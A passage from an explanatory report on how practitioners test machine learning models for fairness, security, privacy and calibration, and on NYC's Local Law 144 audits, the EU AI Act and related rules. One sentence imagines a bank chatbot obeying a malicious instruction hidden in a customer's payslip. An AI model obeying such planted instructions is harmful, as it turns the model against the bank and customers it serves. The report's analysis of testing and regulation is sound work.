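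But the judgement may be wrong if it rests on poor information. If the bank never looks for coached applications, it won't see the loan broker's attacks and may conclude that it isn't a target. Grosse and colleagues also found that prior knowledge of machine learning security affected how people perceived threats. Teams without that knowledge may therefore underestimate the risk and see no reason to learn more.

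In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% that assessed tools periodically and 24% that did so only once.

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found a much lower figure. About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of these had security practices for its risks. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to a summary on the law firm website Alston Privacy.

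The two surveys can both be right. The UK sample was designed to represent all businesses, most of which are very small, and it includes firms that were only considering AI and so had none to secure yet. Related security practices also vary greatly with business size: in the same survey, 48% of large businesses reviewed the security risks of their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of the smallest.

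Neither figure measures attacks on models. A company could count as having a process if it sends the vendor a questionnaire or restricts what staff may paste into a chatbot. The rise from 37% to 64% is good evidence that companies now pay more attention to AI security, but weak evidence that more of them run adversarial tests.

### Privacy: high priority, few tests

In four of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners ranked concerns such as privacy, fairness and transparency. They ranked privacy first in all four, probably because of privacy law. Yet developers' release reports for language models rarely include privacy tests, so people's priorities don't reliably predict what they test.

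One likely reason is that different people handle legal compliance and model development. *Privy* (2025), a paper about a tool for assessing privacy risks early in product design, notes that companies often keep privacy work in a separate part of the organisation. At the bank, a privacy officer might check that customers gave consent and that staff delete old records, while the engineers assume privacy is covered. Nobody then checks whether the trained model reveals whose loans it learned from.

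The other likely reason is a lack of knowledge. A 2023 study included in Deng and colleagues' review found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy. An engineer can calculate a difference in approval rates without special training, but a good membership inference test requires someone who knows how to design the attack and interpret rare false positives. For privacy, a lack of training and suitable tools is therefore a more convincing explanation than a lack of concern.

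### Which explanation fits which property?

The ratings below are judgements, because no study has compared all five explanations across all four properties.

| Explanation | Fairness | Security | Privacy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed method or suitable tool | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Weak for predictions, stronger for chatbots |
| No data on protected groups | Strong for comparing real customers | Not relevant to most tests | Relevant only when comparing groups | Relevant only when comparing groups |
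| Lack of training | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Unknown |
| Weak incentives | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Probably strong |
| Considered judgement | Strong for systems that don't affect people differently | Moderate | Strong where no personal or secret data are involved | Rarely convincing |

There is very little direct evidence on uncertainty. Deng and colleagues don't list it among the topics they searched for. The data science manager's check of calibration by group is the only clear example of an uncertainty test in the two fairness interview studies. In the monitoring survey of 91 practitioners, respondents didn't list calibration among the main things they tracked.

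The bank can check the loan model's calibration with the same 10,000 loans it used to test correctness. The check needs no attacker, protected attributes or extra labels, and the calculation is simple. So missing data or tools probably don't explain why teams skip this test for models that already give probabilities. More likely, nobody asks for it, or the team assumes that an accurate model's probabilities must be right.

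Calibration is harder to test in chatbots, because a tester has to extract a confidence from free text and then pay someone to mark the answers. To find out why teams leave out calibration tests, researchers could ask teams that already measure accuracy on labelled data whether they also measure calibration and, if not, whether they had ever considered it.

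## What happens when the law requires such tests?

If weak incentives are a large part of why teams skip these tests, a legal duty to run them should make a visible difference. The best test case is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

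### The impact ratio

The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. The result is the group's impact ratio. In an example from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is:

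0.40/0.50 = 0.8

US agencies have generally used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, treating a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool narrowly passes. An employer can defend a lower ratio by showing that the tool measures something the job requires, and a higher ratio doesn't prove that the tool is lawful.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the results, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes.

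Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, so the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but the standard deviation of group B's scores is a fifth smaller. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer sets a cutoff for interviews that 5% of group A reach, about 2% of group B will reach it, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.4.

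### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to half an hour on each employer (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The final count was 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. The duty applies only if an employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one will need an audit. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said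 it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. One likely reason is that employers with bad results kept them private. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can be a sensible legal decision, because a published ratio of 0.6 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

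Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Of the audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is a share of audits, whereas nine in 386 is a share of ratios, and one audit can contain many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and every combination of sex and race has 23. If 2.3% of ratios were low and these were scattered at random, about 40% of such audits would contain at least one.

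### What the published audits measured

Some audits provide almost no information about the tool. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so the tool would probably have passed however biased it was.

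Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out. Suppose 40 of 100 known women advance and the rate for men is 50%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and their ratio 0.53 if the tool had rejected them all, while the ratio would be 1.2 if it had advanced them all.

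Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits that disclosed enough information. In the worst case, which unrealistically assigns every missing applicant to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, still far higher than the share of published ratios below 0.8.

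Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and employers. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1 in the pooled data but 0.67 in finance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analysed one vendor's recommendations, those of pymetrics, on 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, and argues for examining each position separately. Averages across positions had hidden adverse impact in individual positions. According to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the tool had an adverse impact on their group.

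Better calculations alone won't fix these audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that automates the required calculations, but still lists data reliability and the choice of metrics among the unsolved problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

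### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that the department had received two complaints, according to Hoodline (2026). The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them, and when the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline to complain, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

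The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Even that review missed the hardest cases, because it would not have included employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They expect stricter enforcement, although that would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires.

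The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, as well as more money and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. It is too early to tell whether any of this will lead to more or better bias audits.

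### What the EU will require of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act covers more properties than Local Law 144. It treats systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes such as hiring, education or deciding who gets credit, so the bank's loan model would count if the bank used it in the EU.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but they were postponed by an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the loan model, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the date that applies to them are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

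Article 9 of the Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they have set beforehand. The other main requirements differ by property:

- **Fairness.** Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against them. Their technical file must cover potentially discriminatory effects. The Act names no fairness metric and sets no limit, so a bank could choose demographic parity or equal opportunity.
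- **Accuracy and robustness.** Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of both throughout the system's life. The developer has to state the accuracy in the instructions for use.
- **Security.** Article 15 also requires resistance to attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model.
- **Privacy.** The same article mentions attacks on confidentiality, which could include membership inference. Otherwise the Act mostly leaves privacy to data protection law.
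- **Uncertainty.** The Act doesn't require calibration or a stated confidence. Developers must give users enough information to interpret the output, and a regulator could argue that a default probability of 3% is misleading if 9% of those borrowers default. But a developer could easily read the accuracy requirement and never test calibration.

The Act also removes one obstacle to fairness testing. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), developers who lack data on race or health can collect it to detect bias, under strict conditions, and the Omnibus extended this permission. A bank that has avoided asking about ethnicity for legal reasons will have less justification for not testing for ethnic bias.

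The public will see little of the testing. Developers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. They must show the test reports to authorities on request but don't have to publish them.

### General-purpose models have different duties

Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to new general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Most developers have to document how they tested a model, but the Act doesn't specify which properties to test. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, and protect them from theft. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

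A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It requires them to assess four risks in every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers should also consider wider harms, such as discrimination and privacy violations, but they have to evaluate these in depth only if they decide the model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

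| Property | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Mandatory, with no set metric | Optional unless the developer identifies a systemic risk |
| Security | Mandatory | Mandatory, but aimed at large-scale harm |
| Privacy | Partly, through attacks on confidentiality | Optional unless the developer identifies a systemic risk |
| Uncertainty | Not named | Not named |

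The security duty covers only failures that create a systemic risk. A bank's chatbot that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's payslip might cost the bank a lot of money without creating one.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that a trained model contains no personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 when those regulators should accept this argument.

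The board rejected the idea that every model is automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider every method that somebody is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The opinion lists tests they can look for, including membership inference, attempts to make the model repeat training data, and attempts to reconstruct records. Regulators should also consider how many tests the developer ran, how often and how well.

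The opinion sets no numerical limit, so developers could use bad tests. For example, a developer could report only an attack's overall accuracy, which can look harmless even if the attack exposes some people with near certainty.

The opinion also doesn't require every developer to run privacy attacks. A developer who accepts that a model contains personal data doesn't have to prove anonymity, though the rest of data protection law then applies. Differential privacy can support a claim of anonymity, but the opinion doesn't specify what epsilon would be enough.

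### Who decides what "appropriate" means?

An engineer can't write a test for "appropriate accuracy" without a number. The EU left the details to its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose planned standards cover bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the European Commission approves a standard and a developer follows it, regulators will presume that the developer has met the matching legal requirement.

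The Commission originally wanted these standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date, and the delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. Such a standard can require a company to assign someone to fairness testing, but it doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

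International standards bodies have published guidance on measuring bias and on testing AI systems, including with metamorphic tests. These documents describe methods but mostly let users set the pass mark. That is partly unavoidable, since an acceptable error rate for a film recommender would be far too high for a pedestrian detector. But standards could require a minimum sample for each group, an uncertainty interval for each result and a test against an adaptive attack.

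### US policy is moving in two directions

In April 2024, federal agencies promised to apply existing civil rights law to automated systems (Justice Department, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*, 2024). A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls this an attack on a foundational protection.

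An executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue. According to Dunham, a judge in a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, ruled that the law can treat the vendor as an employer because it screens applicants on its clients' behalf. If vendors are liable, they have more reason to test, and they are usually the ones with access to the model.

New York State has amended its human rights law to cover disparate impact, which makes it riskier to ignore a bad audit result. Under California employment rules in force since October 2025, courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. California doesn't require these tests, but an employer without them will have a harder time in court. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes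 increasingly complex rules for employers there. Separate state privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026).

### Tests, published tests or paperwork?

Local Law 144 produced evidence that barely existed before, which is a fair argument for mandatory audits. Researchers can now compare 116 audits, and they found the random scores and missing applicants only because employers had to publish something. The law also created work for auditors, and at least one employer stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. Later laws could fix many of the faults by requiring a central register, a standard format and results for each position.

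Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because employers and vendors use it as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

Both sides lack the most important evidence, because nobody has measured how many employers tested their tools before the law, or whether Black and Asian applicants now get more interviews. The auditors' accounts suggest that the law led to more tests than were published. Unpublished tests can still help applicants if an employer fixes or drops a bad tool, but the employer can also ignore the results.

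The critics are probably right about Local Law 144 as the city enforced it until 2025, because employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them, and those that published nothing were unlikely to be checked. Meta's housing settlement worked better as a testing duty because it named the adverts it covered, set numerical targets and funded an outside reviewer, though the targets had gaps. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will give regulators stronger powers than New York's, but companies will assess themselves and keep most results private. If the rules do make banks test their loan models from December 2027, the public may have no way to count the tests.
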